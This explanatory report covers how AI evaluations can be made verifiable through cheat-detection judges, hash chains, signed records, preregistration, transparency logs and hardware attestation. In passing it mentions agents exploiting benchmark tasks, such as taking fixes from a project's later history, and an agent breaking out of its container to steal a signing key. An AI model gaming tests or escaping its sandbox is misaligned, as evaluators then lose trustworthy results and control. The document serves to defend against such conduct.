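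CAISI makes such reviews more reliable by having multiple models review each transcript and combining their scores, which reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes. It also gives the models the intended solution, because without it they tend to mistake a legitimate route for a shortcut on hacking challenges. While developing the system, CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much and used human checks to narrow the criteria.

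Publishing transcripts lets outsiders review evaluations themselves. The maintainers of SWE-bench host logs of leaderboard submissions. Once people discovered that agents could find fixes in a project's later history, community members checked those logs to see how much this had affected the rankings. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own runs had allowed it. The benchmark's documentation had not clearly specified whether to allow it.

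### What to do with accused and undecided runs

When violations are rare, CAISI suggests manually reviewing the flagged runs and discarding those in which the agent cheated. When they are common, it suggests adding a model judge to the scoring system that automatically marks rule-breaking runs as failures. The second approach takes less human labour, but any successful run that the judge wrongly flags is scored as a failure.

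Suppose that all 410 passes in the running example are honest, that every task has some weakness, and that BenchShield performs as it did in its test. It would wrongly flag about 25 of the passes as dishonest (3 in 50) and leave another 82 undecided (10 in 50). Failing only the flagged runs would lower the score from 82.0% to 77.0%. Failing the undecided ones as well would lower it to 60.6%.

Counting every undecided run as a pass would give agents credit for exploits that leave poor evidence. In BenchShield's test, eight of the 60 replayed exploits ended without a verdict. The evaluator could report the score both ways until somebody has read the transcripts, of which there are 107 in this example. It can reduce that number by repairing weak tasks before the run, because an honest agent does less that needs explaining when the task is sound.

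## How do hashes and logs tie a task to its result?

Anyone who checks a finished run works from the stored specification, transcript, submission and score. The check means little if one of these files comes from another run. An evaluator can use hashes to link the files, but must record the hashes together and during the run.

### Two correct hashes, wrongly paired

Suppose the evaluator in the running example gives the system the 500 tasks twice. On Monday, under the 30-minute limit in the published specification, the system passes 410, or 82.0%. On Tuesday, under a two-hour limit, it passes 430, or 86.0%. The evaluator then publishes the hash of Monday's specification next to the hash of Tuesday's results. Both files match their hashes, and signing each file would not change that. Because neither file refers to the other, a reader wrongly concludes that the system beat the 85% pass mark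 with 30 minutes per task.

The same mix-up can happen by accident. Evaluation software often saves a model's answers to reuse them instead of running the model again. If somebody then changes the task, the software may score old answers against the new task. *MMLU Redux and Fixing the caching*, a note attached to a code change in Hugging Face's evaluation framework Lighteval, describes a safeguard. Lighteval now hashes the task's configuration and compares only answers produced under the same hash.

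A full evaluation record extends this idea. Every output carries the hash of the whole specification that it answers.

### Choosing the bytes to hash

A settings file might contain the line {"limit_minutes": 30, "pass_mark": 0.85}. Reordering the two settings, adding a space or writing 0.850 would change the file's hash but not its meaning. A canonical form prevents this by allowing only one way to write each piece of data. It might require alphabetical order, no optional spaces, one notation for numbers and one character encoding. RFC 8785 is a published set of such rules for JSON, the text format used here.

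Evaluation logs do not always fit these rules. UK AISI warns that Inspect's logs may contain NaN ("not a number") and infinity, which Python's JSON reader accepts but web browsers' readers do not. Inspect can also store logs in two file formats, and converting between them changes the bytes but not the evaluation. The evaluator can avoid both problems by hashing the file as the harness first saved it and never reformatting that copy.

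The rules must also encode different data differently. If the software joins the task number and attempt number end to end, attempt 12 at task 1 and attempt 2 at task 11 both become "112" and share a hash. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) formally requires that any two different events differ in at least one encoded field. Giving each number a fixed length is one way to meet this requirement.

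Changing how a log computes its hashes can cause false reports of tampering. According to the documentation of *waxseal*, a logging library, one production system added fields to the data that went into each hash without marking the new version. Every older entry then failed verification. A version label in each entry lets the checker apply the rules that were used to hash that entry.

### From the manifest to a signed record

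The evaluator first hashes each component of the evaluation separately:

hₖ = H(cₖ)

Here H is the hash function and cₖ is one component, such as the dataset, the container image, the harness, the agent's software, the scoring code or the file with the limits and the pass mark. The manifest M lists the name and hash of every component, and then gets a hash of its own:

m = H(M)

With SHA-256, m is 32 bytes long and identifies the entire specification. A change to any component changes m, and the separate hashes in the manifest show which component changed.

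The manifest identifies a component exactly only if it gives an exact version. A list of required packages without version numbers will have the same hash next month, even though installing from it may fetch different code. Model names can also be inexact. An example in lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry Points*, the documentation of a widely used evaluation program, loads a model with "revision=main", which means whatever version the model's owner currently keeps on the main branch. The sample result file in Hugging Face's *Saving and reading results* identifies its model, GPT-2, more precisely, by a 40-character commit hash. For a model behind a provider's interface, the evaluator has no weights to hash, so the manifest can contain only the name that the provider reports, unless secure hardware attests to the model.

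Before the first task, the harness generates a long random number r, which identifies the run. Two runs of the same specification have the same m, so without r someone could take the better answer to each task from the two runs and present the results as a single run.

When the system finishes a task, the harness adds an entry to its log:

eⱼ = (r, m, j, i, H(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the output for task i, and j is the entry's position in the log. The entry needs both i and j because tasks do not finish in order. Inspect, for instance, runs up to 11 at a time by default. Task numbers also have to stay the same between sessions. UK AISI cautions that Inspect's automatic numbering does not work correctly with a shuffled dataset, and recommends giving each sample a fixed ID in that case.

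The harness then links the entries into a hash chain:

L₀ = H(r ‖ m)

Lⱼ = H(Lⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ)

The symbol ‖ joins the two values end to end. Each L depends on every entry before it, so L₅₀₀ is a fingerprint of the whole sequence of outputs.

Scoring comes next. The evaluator hashes the scorer on the machine where it will run, just before it starts, and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. The scorer writes a list V with one line per task, containing the task number, the hash of the output it read and the verdict. The evaluator combines everything into a final record and signs it:

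F = (r, m, L₅₀₀, H(scorer), H(V), 410/500)

signature = Sign(private key, F)

A checker with the files can recompute every hash in F, count the passes in V and check the signature with the public key. Monday's specification no longer matches Tuesday's results, because each of Tuesday's 500 entries contains the hash of a manifest with a two-hour limit.

Software developers already sign test results in a similar way. The in-toto framework, which records the steps in producing software, has a format for this. Each signed statement contains the hashes of the tested files, the test configuration and an overall result, and can name the tests that passed or failed. In the running example, it would list 410 names under "passed" and 90 under "failed". The signature covers the exact bytes of the statement, so the checker does not need to put the statement into canonical form. But the format has no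 standard field for a numerical score or for the outputs of the system under test, so an evaluator would have to add both.

### What the mathematics guarantees

Kao proves three theorems about a similar construction, in which each record consists of k hashed fields and a signature. A collision means two different inputs with the same hash. The chance that an attacker can make one record fit two different events satisfies

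P(double use) ≤ k × P(collision)

and the chance of getting a record accepted for an event that the key's owner never signed satisfies

P(false record) ≤ k × P(collision) + P(forged signature)

Both chances are negligible if the hash function is sound and the key is secret. The second theorem does not cover an attacker who has stolen the key.

In the third theorem, Kao argues that two different sequences of records cannot produce the same final chain value unless somebody finds a collision. The proof has a gap when the sequences have different lengths. Kao's chain starts from a string of zeros, so the final values could also match without a collision if the extra records at the start of the longer sequence hashed to all zeros. Nobody knows how to find such records for SHA-256, so the gap is unlikely to matter in practice, but putting the position j into each entry closes it. The last entries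 of a 500-entry log and a 480-entry log then contain different numbers, so the two chains can end in the same value only through a collision.

Kao calls this property non-equivocation, a term that usually means something stronger. The theorem rules out two histories with the same final value, but an evaluator could still keep two histories with different final values and show each to a different audience.

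### Three changes and how they show up

Deleting the log entries for 20 crashed tasks would raise the score to 85.4% (410/480). However, the hash after each gap would no longer match the entries before it, the position numbers would skip, and the log would no longer cover all 500 tasks in the manifest. Renumbering the entries and recomputing the chain would fix the first two faults, but the final hash would then differ from the L₅₀₀ in the signed record.

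Replacing a failed repair with a working one is no easier to hide. If the output for task 37 changes, its hash no longer matches the log entry. Updating the entry to match changes the chain's hashes from that point on, so the last hash no longer matches the signed record.

The third change is to the scorer. In the opening example, an engineer quietly corrected a scorer that had wrongly rejected six repairs. The corrected scorer's hash differs from the one in the manifest. If the engineer edits the manifest to match, m changes, but all 500 log entries still contain the old value. The evaluator can correct the scorer openly by keeping the first record and signing a second one with the same r, m and L₅₀₀, the new scorer's hash, the new score of 416/500 and the reason for the change. Readers can then see that the outputs stayed the same and only the scoring changed.

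Nakrani (2026) tested how well AuditWeave, a small Python library, detects such changes. The library keeps a hash chain for AI-assisted work such as financial audits. It records six types of event: a source document, a retrieval, a data transformation, a model's output, a decision and a human sign-off. Each event also names the earlier events it depends on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the evidence. In an AI evaluation, a reviewer could trace the 82.0% back through the verdicts to the outputs and the tasks.

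Nakrani altered 2,000 freshly built logs, 500 in each of four ways: editing a field, swapping two events, deleting an event and inserting a forged one. Verification detected every alteration. As Nakrani points out, a hash chain detects such changes by design, so the trials mainly show that the code has no obvious bug. They do not estimate how many real attacks the library would catch, because a real attacker could recompute the hashes after changing the log.

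Deleting entries from the end of a log is harder to detect. No entry follows the last one, so a log missing its final ten entries looks like an intact, shorter log. Nakrani's explanation of why deletions fail verification does not cover this case. In the construction above, the signed record and the manifest's list of 500 tasks would expose the missing entries.

The chain adds little time to an evaluation. AuditWeave took 22.42 microseconds to record an event, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds it took to add the event to an ordinary list, but a single call to a model typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. A log with 500 outputs and 500 verdicts would take about 25 milliseconds to record and 12 milliseconds to verify, at the speeds Nakrani measured for logs of that length.

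### Proving one item out of 500

An evaluator may want to show a regulator the result of one disputed task without handing over the other 499. A hash chain is awkward for this because, to confirm that entry 37 belongs to the chain, the regulator needs the chain value before it and all 463 entries after it.

A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes with a single value, the root, at the top. For each task, the evaluator takes a record with the task number, output hash and verdict, and hashes it to make a leaf. Twelve blank leaves bring the total from 500 to 512, which is 2⁹. The evaluator then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the resulting 256 values in pairs, and continues until only the root is left:

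leaf = H(0 ‖ record)

parent = H(1 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a value inside the tree as a record. The evaluator adds the root to the signed record F.

To prove that record 37 is in the tree, the evaluator supplies the record and nine sibling hashes, one for each level below the root. The first is the leaf for record 38, the second covers records 39 and 40, and the third covers records 33 to 36. The last covers the other half of the tree, leaves 257 to 512. The regulator hashes record 37, combines the result with the nine siblings in order, and checks that the final value equals the signed root. With SHA-256, the siblings total 9 × 32 = 288 bytes. If anyone has changed the record, the calculation gives a different root.

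For 500 tasks, a plain list of all the leaf hashes would take only 16,000 bytes and work just as well. The tree becomes worthwhile for much larger logs. In a log of ten million tool calls, one proof needs 24 hashes (768 bytes), while the full list would take 320 megabytes.

The proof shows that a record is in the tree, but the regulator needs all 500 verdicts to check the total of 410. The tree does make spot checks fairer. If the regulator chooses 30 tasks after the evaluator has published the root, the evaluator cannot alter those 30 records undetected before handing them over.

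### Answers short enough to guess

The first sibling hash in the proof for record 37 is the hash of record 38 alone. If the regulator already knows almost all of record 38, it can guess the rest and check the guess against the hash.

An evaluator who wants to keep a multiple-choice answer key secret for now can't do so by publishing a separate hash of each answer. A reader can hash "A", "B", "C" and "D" and see which one matches, so each answer takes at most four tries. A key with 500 answers takes at most 2,000, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Hashing the question together with the answer doesn't help if the reader knows the question.

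The cure is the random string described earlier for commitments, known as a salt. For each answer aᵢ, the evaluator draws a secret salt sᵢ and publishes

Cᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ i ‖ aᵢ)

With a 256-bit salt, a reader would have to guess the salt as well as the letter, which is infeasible. Each answer needs its own salt, because otherwise opening one commitment would reveal the shared salt and expose all the others to guessing. Kao's construction encodes each event deterministically, so a field with few possible values also stays secret only if the evaluator adds a random value to the event.

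If the salt is secret, nobody can check an answer until the evaluator opens the commitment. This is a problem for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, because publishing the answer key would be harmful but developers still need to mark their own models. A 2023 protocol called hashmarking addresses this by publishing the questions with hashes of the answers. A developer hashes the model's answer and checks whether it matches the published hash.

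Hashmarking uses the text of the question as the salt. An attacker therefore cannot prepare one table of hashes and use it on every question, but can still guess the answer to a single question. To slow down guessing, the protocol uses a deliberately slow hash function. One suggested setting takes about a minute per hash on one processor core. At that speed, an attacker could still find the answer to a multiple-choice question with options A to D within four minutes. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take about a week on one core, or less than two hours on 100 cores. An attacker with a language model could save time by trying the likeliest names first.

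The questions therefore need answers that are obscure and unambiguous, because a correct answer spelled differently has a different hash. An auditor sends each expert's questions to the other experts, who return hashes of their answers. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match. The auditor never receives the answers themselves. But hashmarking doesn't prevent a developer from reporting a false score.

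### What current tools record

The main evaluation harnesses already save many parts of a joint record. Lm-evaluation-harness attaches the commit hash of the code, four random seeds and details of the environment to its results. By default it also saves every output. Its code has stored hashes of the question's data, the prompt and the target answer with each saved output. Comparing these hashes can reveal that two laboratories used different questions, but not that somebody later changed a model's answer or its score, because neither has a hash. The code also converts the question's data to JSON without sorting the fields, so the same question with its fields in a different order gets a different hash. The check_integrity option, which is off by default, runs some of the software's own tests for the chosen tasks but does not check stored results.

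Lighteval hashes the questions, the full prompts, the input tokens and the continuation tokens (those that follow the prompt). It then combines the sample hashes into one value per task, according to Hugging Face's *Logging*. It also records a version number that identifies the dataset and the exact definition of the metric. If two laboratories get different scores, they can first compare these values to see whether they ran the same test.

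The hashes in Hugging Face's sample result file are 16 hexadecimal digits long, or 64 bits. That is enough to catch accidental changes, but it is weak protection against somebody who prepares two versions of a dataset in advance. Finding two inputs with the same 64-bit hash takes about four billion tries, which an ordinary computer can manage, while SHA-256 would require about 2¹²⁸.

Inspect's log contains the configuration and, for every sample, the input, output, target answer and score. A user can export the configuration and run the evaluation again with the same settings. If someone disputes a result, some raw requests and responses may be missing, because by default Inspect saves them for only the first few calls to each model and any calls that failed. An option saves them all. The log can also contain outputs from two sessions, because when a user retries an interrupted run, Inspect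 writes a new log that reuses the finished samples. UK AISI describes a detailed history of edits but no hash chain or signature. An evaluator who wants those has to hash and sign the finished log with other software.

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, produces accuracy logs that are too large to submit. Under its rules, submitters must shorten these logs with a standard tool and keep the originals, which reviewers may ask to see. *Submission Generation*, from MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, places the shortening before the final automatic check. A reviewer who receives an original weeks later needs to know that the submitter made the short version from that file. A hash of the full log, submitted with the short version, can establish this.

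### When a false record passes every check

A hash computed after tampering matches the altered file, so the evaluator should hash the task files before the agent starts, the submission at handoff, and each verdict as it leaves the scorer. Nakrani explicitly assumes that the software records events accurately. An attacker who controls the harness could make it report the approved scorer's hash while running a different scorer. Detecting this requires evidence from outside the harness, such as a hardware attestation.

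Anyone who steals the signing key can sign any record. If the harness keeps the private key on its own machine, an agent that breaks out of its container may be able to read it. A separate signing device is safer because it returns signatures and never releases the key. An intruder could still send it a false record to sign, so the device should keep its own list of what it has signed. After a theft, the owner can announce that the key is no longer valid, but readers must still decide which earlier signatures to believe, because the thief can put any date on a forged record. Records that other people held before the theft remain credible.

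An operator who controls both the log and the key can change 15 verdicts from fail to pass, recompute every hash that depends on them and sign the new record, which now shows 425/500 and meets the pass mark. At the speed Nakrani measured, rebuilding a chain of 1,000 entries would take about 25 milliseconds. Every check of the new record succeeds because the checker compares the operator's files only with one another.

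The remedy is anchoring, which means giving the latest value of the chain to a recipient the operator does not control, such as a regulator or a public log. The value is 32 bytes long, and the recipient does not need to see the outputs. If the operator later rebuilds the chain, the new final value will differ from the one the recipient holds. Anchoring also reveals when a log's last entries are missing. Nakrani leaves anchoring to future work, and Kao assumes that a suitable outside log exists.

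The less often the evaluator anchors the chain, the more an operator can rewrite. Arcaeon, which maintains a similar logging tool, points out that the longest gap between deposits matters more than the average. If the evaluator deposits the chain's value after every 50 tasks, then just before the deposit at task 150, an operator can still rewrite the results of tasks 101 to 149 without contradicting anything outsiders hold. If that deposit fails and the next one comes at task 200, the operator can rewrite about twice as many results. If the evaluator makes its only deposit after scoring, the operator can first rewrite the whole run, or repeat it several times and deposit only the best result. Preventing this requires trusted timestamps and a list of planned runs that outsiders hold from the start.

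## How can a reader tell that the criteria came first and no run was left out?

An evaluator can sign an accurate record of a run and still mislead readers. Suppose the system in the running example scores 82.0%, below the planned pass mark of 85%. The evaluator could lower the mark to 80% and rebuild the record to match, so that the system passes. Or the evaluator could keep the mark at 85%, repeat the run until a score reaches it, and publish only the record of that run, so that readers don't learn about the failed attempts.

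### How much can luck add?

Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a model that are all equally good, each with an 82% chance of passing any given task. If the errors are independent, the standard error of one variant's score on 500 tasks is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The developer can therefore expect a best score of about 85.4%, which is above the pass mark. The winning variant was only lucky, and on fresh tasks it would again score about 82% on average.

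| Runs | Expected best score | Chance that at least one reaches 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 4% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 20% |
| 10 | 84.6% | 36% |
| 27 | 85.4% | 70% |

Real variants attempt the same 500 tasks and tend to fail the same hard ones, so their errors are partly correlated. If the correlation between any two variants' scores were 0.75, the expected gain would halve and the best score would be about 83.7%.

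A reader can allow for this luck only if they know the number of runs. For example, the best of 27 scores would have to be about 87% to be as convincing as a single score of 85%.

### The 27 variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tracked the models that companies tested there under hidden names from January to March 2025. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Meta's total was 43 including the separate leaderboard for vision models. The companies did not have to publish the scores of these variants.

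Singh and colleagues did not have the private scores either, so they could not show that Meta published its best one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites their paper for that claim.

To see what a company could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which made both models and competes on the leaderboard.

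In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect. It noted that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, as expected from chance. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider could test several variants if there was capacity.

Much of the dispute concerns a simulation by Singh and colleagues. Their paper reports its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The operator's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result depends on the width of the bell curve from which the simulation draws scores, which Singh and colleagues chose. It also argues that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help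 a company find its best model. In the operator's own simulation, which used identical models and real voting data, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes added only about 11 points. On the usual scale for such scores, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead.

The operator is right that luck fades on a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes. But it stays in a score that a developer publishes once, on a fixed set of 500 tasks. New votes also don't remove the advantage a company gains by picking the variant that best suits Arena's voters, because that advantage is real on Arena, though it may not exist elsewhere.

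Arena's April 2026 rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies test several anonymous variants. Arena shares the results privately, and a company can withdraw a variant before its score has settled. If the company later releases a model that it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Once a test of an already public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. Singh and colleagues wanted the same rules for private variants, and a public limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time.

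### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means recording the plan for a study before collecting the data. Leading medical journals have required it for clinical trials since 2005, partly because researchers often left disappointing trials unpublished.

A plan for an AI evaluation should contain the task specification and the rules for handling the results. The rules cover how many runs there will be, which one counts, when the evaluator may repeat a crashed task or drop a faulty one, and how detected cheating affects the score. METR had three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, and without its usual rule for cheating, it could have picked whichever it preferred.

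Some AI researchers already preregister in detail. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of actions, has five public registrations on the Open Science Framework, an online registry. The researchers hashed the files behind every analysis. They set a one-time marker before each look at real outcome data and logged every access. One registration includes a note, posted after the run, on deviations from the plan.

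Plans often have to change. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) keeps its original plan intact and adds each change as an amendment. An index shows which version governs each analysis, so readers can see what changed.

*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how a model's persona drifts during long coding sessions, comes with 15 hashed planning documents. Thirteen are marked as locked between 23 and 29 April 2026, and the other two were still unsigned drafts. The researchers removed their names from six of the documents for anonymous peer review, so those copies now fail the hash check. The check can't distinguish this harmless edit from a changed prediction. *Credit Without Ground Truth* avoids the problem by providing a separate list of hashes for the anonymized copies.

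The hashes released with ContextEcho let readers check that the documents haven't changed since the release. But confirming the April dates requires evidence from a third party, such as a registry like OSF that records when it receives a plan.

### Trusted timestamps

RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, lets an evaluator prove a plan's date without showing the plan to anyone:

1. The evaluator hashes the plan and sends the hash to a timestamping authority, an organisation with a reliable clock and a signing key.
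2. The authority combines the hash, the current time and a serial number into a short statement, signs it and returns it. This signed statement is called a token.
3. The evaluator stores the token with the plan.
4. Later, a reader hashes the plan, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the authority's signature.

The token shows that the plan existed by the stated time, provided the authority is honest and its key is safe. An evaluator can reduce the risk of a false timestamp by getting tokens from two unrelated authorities.

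A timestamp on the plan does not show when the run took place. The evaluator could finish the run on Monday, write a plan to fit the result, have it timestamped on Tuesday and claim that the run started on Wednesday. The times in the evaluator's log can't rule this out, because the evaluator controls the software that wrote them.

The evaluator could use a public source of random numbers to choose the tasks after the plan is timestamped. If the plan is timestamped on Monday and a number published on Tuesday evening selects 500 tasks from a pool of 5,000, the evaluator can't have known on Monday which tasks would count. The evaluator could still do a secret early run, but it would have to cover most of the pool rather than just 500 tasks.

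### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public, append-only list of hashes, usually built as a Merkle tree. A timestamping authority, by contrast, does not have to publish a list of what it has signed. The log's operator adds each new hash and regularly signs the tree's root together with the number of entries. A person who submits a hash gets back the sibling hashes that connect it to a signed root.

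Outsiders called monitors check that the operator has not changed old entries. Suppose a monitor saves the root R₄ when the log has four entries. After four more arrive, the new root is

R₈ = H(1 ‖ R₄ ‖ N)

where N is the root of a small tree containing only the new entries. The operator sends N to the monitor, who combines it with the saved R₄ and compares the result with the new signed root. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the two values would differ.

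The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. Monitors catch this by comparing the signed roots they have received. Their saved copies of those roots are also independent evidence that an entry was in the log by a certain time, so readers don't have to rely entirely on the operator's clock. Rekor, created for signed software, is a public log of this kind.

### Hidden runs and rival plans

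Neither tool reveals what the evaluator chose not to publish. Suppose the evaluator gets timestamps for six plans that differ only in the pass mark, from 80% to 85%. The system scores 82%, and the evaluator publishes only the plan with the 82% mark, which has a valid timestamp from before the run. Similarly, a developer could register 27 runs separately and publish only the best one.

A transparency log would contain all six plans, but only as hashes. If the evaluator added random strings to keep the plans secret, readers could not tell that the entries belonged together. The evaluator could also use several signing keys or different logs.

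One remedy is to have the evaluator get the next number from an outside registrar before each run, and later provide a result or an explanation for every number. A reader can then see that a published score came from, say, run 14 of 27. The registrar can also refuse a second plan for the same evaluation unless the evaluator files it as a public amendment. NAAIMES recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final test run. The evaluator should have to choose the label when requesting the number, because otherwise they could relabel a disappointing final run as a debugging run.

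Numbering works only if the evaluator requests a number for every run. A stronger rule is registration before access, under which whoever holds the test questions or the model releases them only after the plan is on file. This prevents the evaluator from running the test before filing the plan, but not from running it repeatedly after getting access.

A benchmark's owner can count repeated runs by keeping the answers secret and running the scorer. Developers submit their outputs, and the scorer logs each submission before returning a score. A developer who compares 27 scores then leaves 27 entries, although it could spread them over several accounts. The log also has to be public for readers to see the count. Chatbot Arena's operator had to register every variant to test it, but readers only learned how many there were from outside researchers.

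Comparing many variants is a normal part of developing a model, and it does not inflate the final score if the developer compares them on tasks that don't count toward that score. NAAIMES suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% of the set for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. In the running example, the developer could compare all 27 variants on about 375 tasks and then run the winner once on the other 125. Its expected score would be 82%, and selection would not inflate it. But the standard error on 125 tasks is 3.4 points, twice as large as on the full set, so splitting a small benchmark this way makes the result less precise. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks in each part matters more.

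### PRML, a worked design

The Pre-Registered ML Manifest (PRML) turns part of a plan into a small file that software can check. The example in *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* has nine fields:

- the version of the format
- an ID for the claim
- the creation time
- the metric
- the comparison, such as "at least"
- the threshold
- the dataset's name and hash
- the random seed
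- the producer of the manifest

The software puts the file into canonical form, hashes it and gets an RFC 3161 timestamp for the hash. The user can also enter the hash in Rekor. After the run, a checker recomputes the hash. It returns PASS if the observed score meets the threshold, FAIL if it does not, and TAMPERED if the file no longer matches its hash.

In the running example, the evaluator locks a threshold of 0.85 before the run and the system scores 0.82, so the checker returns FAIL. If the evaluator then changes the threshold to 0.80, the checker returns TAMPERED, even though 0.82 is above the new threshold.

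PRML's developer acknowledges that PRML can't yet link the manifest to evidence from the run that produced the score. In the basic version, the user types in the observed score, which could be the best of 27. The nine fields also leave out much of the specification, including the model, the prompts, the scoring code and the rule for crashed tasks. An evaluator who left crashed tasks out of the count could enter the higher score and get a PASS. An adapter for Inspect, *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*, also records the model version and the number of samples. It checks a saved log too, but that log can be edited.

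A valid manifest can contain false or useless values. In the published example, the dataset's hash is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. This is presumably a placeholder, but the same value in a real manifest would go unnoticed until someone hashed the dataset.

PRML is a one-person project, and its developer is seeking outside reviewers in *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*. They would check whether two versions of the software could produce different bytes from the same criteria, and whether one sealed commitment could open as two different sets of criteria. In the second case, the evaluator could again choose the criteria after seeing the score.

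The need for such a tool may also be smaller than its developer first thought. One assurance firm told the developer that its managed assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. If the firm and its client both keep a copy, neither can change the plan alone, so a timestamp adds little for them. A timestamp is more useful to a regulator or customer who has seen neither copy and worries that the firm and the client changed the plan together.

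### How common is preregistration?

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public reporting on 635 AI benchmarks and found the field for a preregistration link empty for all of them. This does not show that nobody preregisters, because the field is part of the paper's own new reporting tool and older documentation had no reason to include it. Another new field, for whether a benchmark is still maintained, was also empty for every benchmark. ContextEcho and similar projects show that some researchers do preregister, but there is no good estimate of how many.

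The same data contain better evidence of how hard it is to notice selective reporting. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so a reader usually has no second score to compare with the first. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 cases (52%). Different settings could explain many of these gaps, so they do not measure cherry-picking.

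### What guidance and law require

NAAIMES calls preregistration best practice in its July 2026 guidance. It describes a demanding version, in which evaluators review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model for testing. This description appears only in the glossary. In the main text, NAAIMES asks evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance and to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. It does not ask them to publish the plan or have it timestamped, so an outsider would have to rely on the evaluator's own files.

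The NAAIMES guidance builds on NIST's January 2026 guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, which it still cites as an initial public draft. According to PRML's developer, the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to preregistration in science. Neither document is legally binding.

The EU has gone further for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Its AI Act requires providers to test these systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, and to keep technical documentation for ten years, including test logs and dated, signed test reports. These duties don't apply yet. For general-purpose models, the EU has a voluntary code of practice. NAAIMES notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be demonstrably valid and reproducible.

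New York City requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply without setting one in advance. The EU's rule does require thresholds to be set in advance, but providers date and sign their own test reports. A regulator who suspected a provider of backdating a threshold would need a timestamp or a copy of the plan from someone other than the provider.

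## Can hardware show which model and which test produced a score?

The records described so far come from software that the evaluator or the machine's operator controls, so a false record can pass every check. Some processors can themselves record which programs the machine loaded and sign that record with a private key that the operator should not be able to read.

### From power-on to a signed statement

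A computer starts in stages, as Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains for non-specialists. A small program built into the chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the core of the operating system. Only then can an application such as a harness start. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. The hash goes into a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

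new value = H(old value ‖ H(next stage))

The register has a fixed value at power-on, so its final value depends on every stage and their order, like the last value of a hash chain. Because a measured boot does not block anything, a machine with an altered operating system starts normally but ends up with a different value in the register.

The chip reports this value to outsiders in an attestation. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write its simplest form as

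σ = Sign(private key, H(code), nonce)

The chip derives its private key from secrets that the manufacturer burned into it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate lets an outsider confirm that the hash was signed by a genuine chip and not by someone using another key.

The nonce is a random number that the outsider picks for this one request. Without it, the operator could save an attestation made under the approved software, install something else and present the old attestation. The outsider can detect this because the old attestation contains the wrong number.

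An outsider can't tell from the measured value alone which software the machine loaded. If the software has a reproducible build, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same bytes, anyone can rebuild it from its published source and work out the value the chip should report. Trask and colleagues point out that one person who does this and publishes a different value is enough to expose a substitution. Somebody still has to read the source code to find out whether the software does what it should.

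### Adding the model, the test and the result

A secure enclave starts from a software image that the chip measures in this way. The model's weights and the test questions are secret and arrive later, so the first measurement does not cover them. The software inside the enclave hashes them on arrival and passes the hashes to the chip, which signs them together with its own measurement. In the running example, the finished statement could be

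A = Sign(private key, image, H(model), H(audit code), H(dataset), 410/500, nonce)

Here "image" is the measured value of the software image, the only item the chip measured itself. The chip signs the other values without checking them, so a faulty image could give the chip the hash of the wrong file. The reader therefore relies on the published image to hash the files it actually used and report the result it got.

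The Attestable Audits protocol of Schnabl and colleagues produces a statement of this kind:

1. The enclave starts from a published image, generates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and attests to the image and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer then uses the public key to send the model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the audit code and dataset. The operator cannot substitute a key of its own, because the attestation covers the key.
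3. The enclave decrypts the files, hashes them and runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox.
4. The audit code returns a single overall result. The enclave publishes an attestation that joins the hashes to this result in a transparency log.

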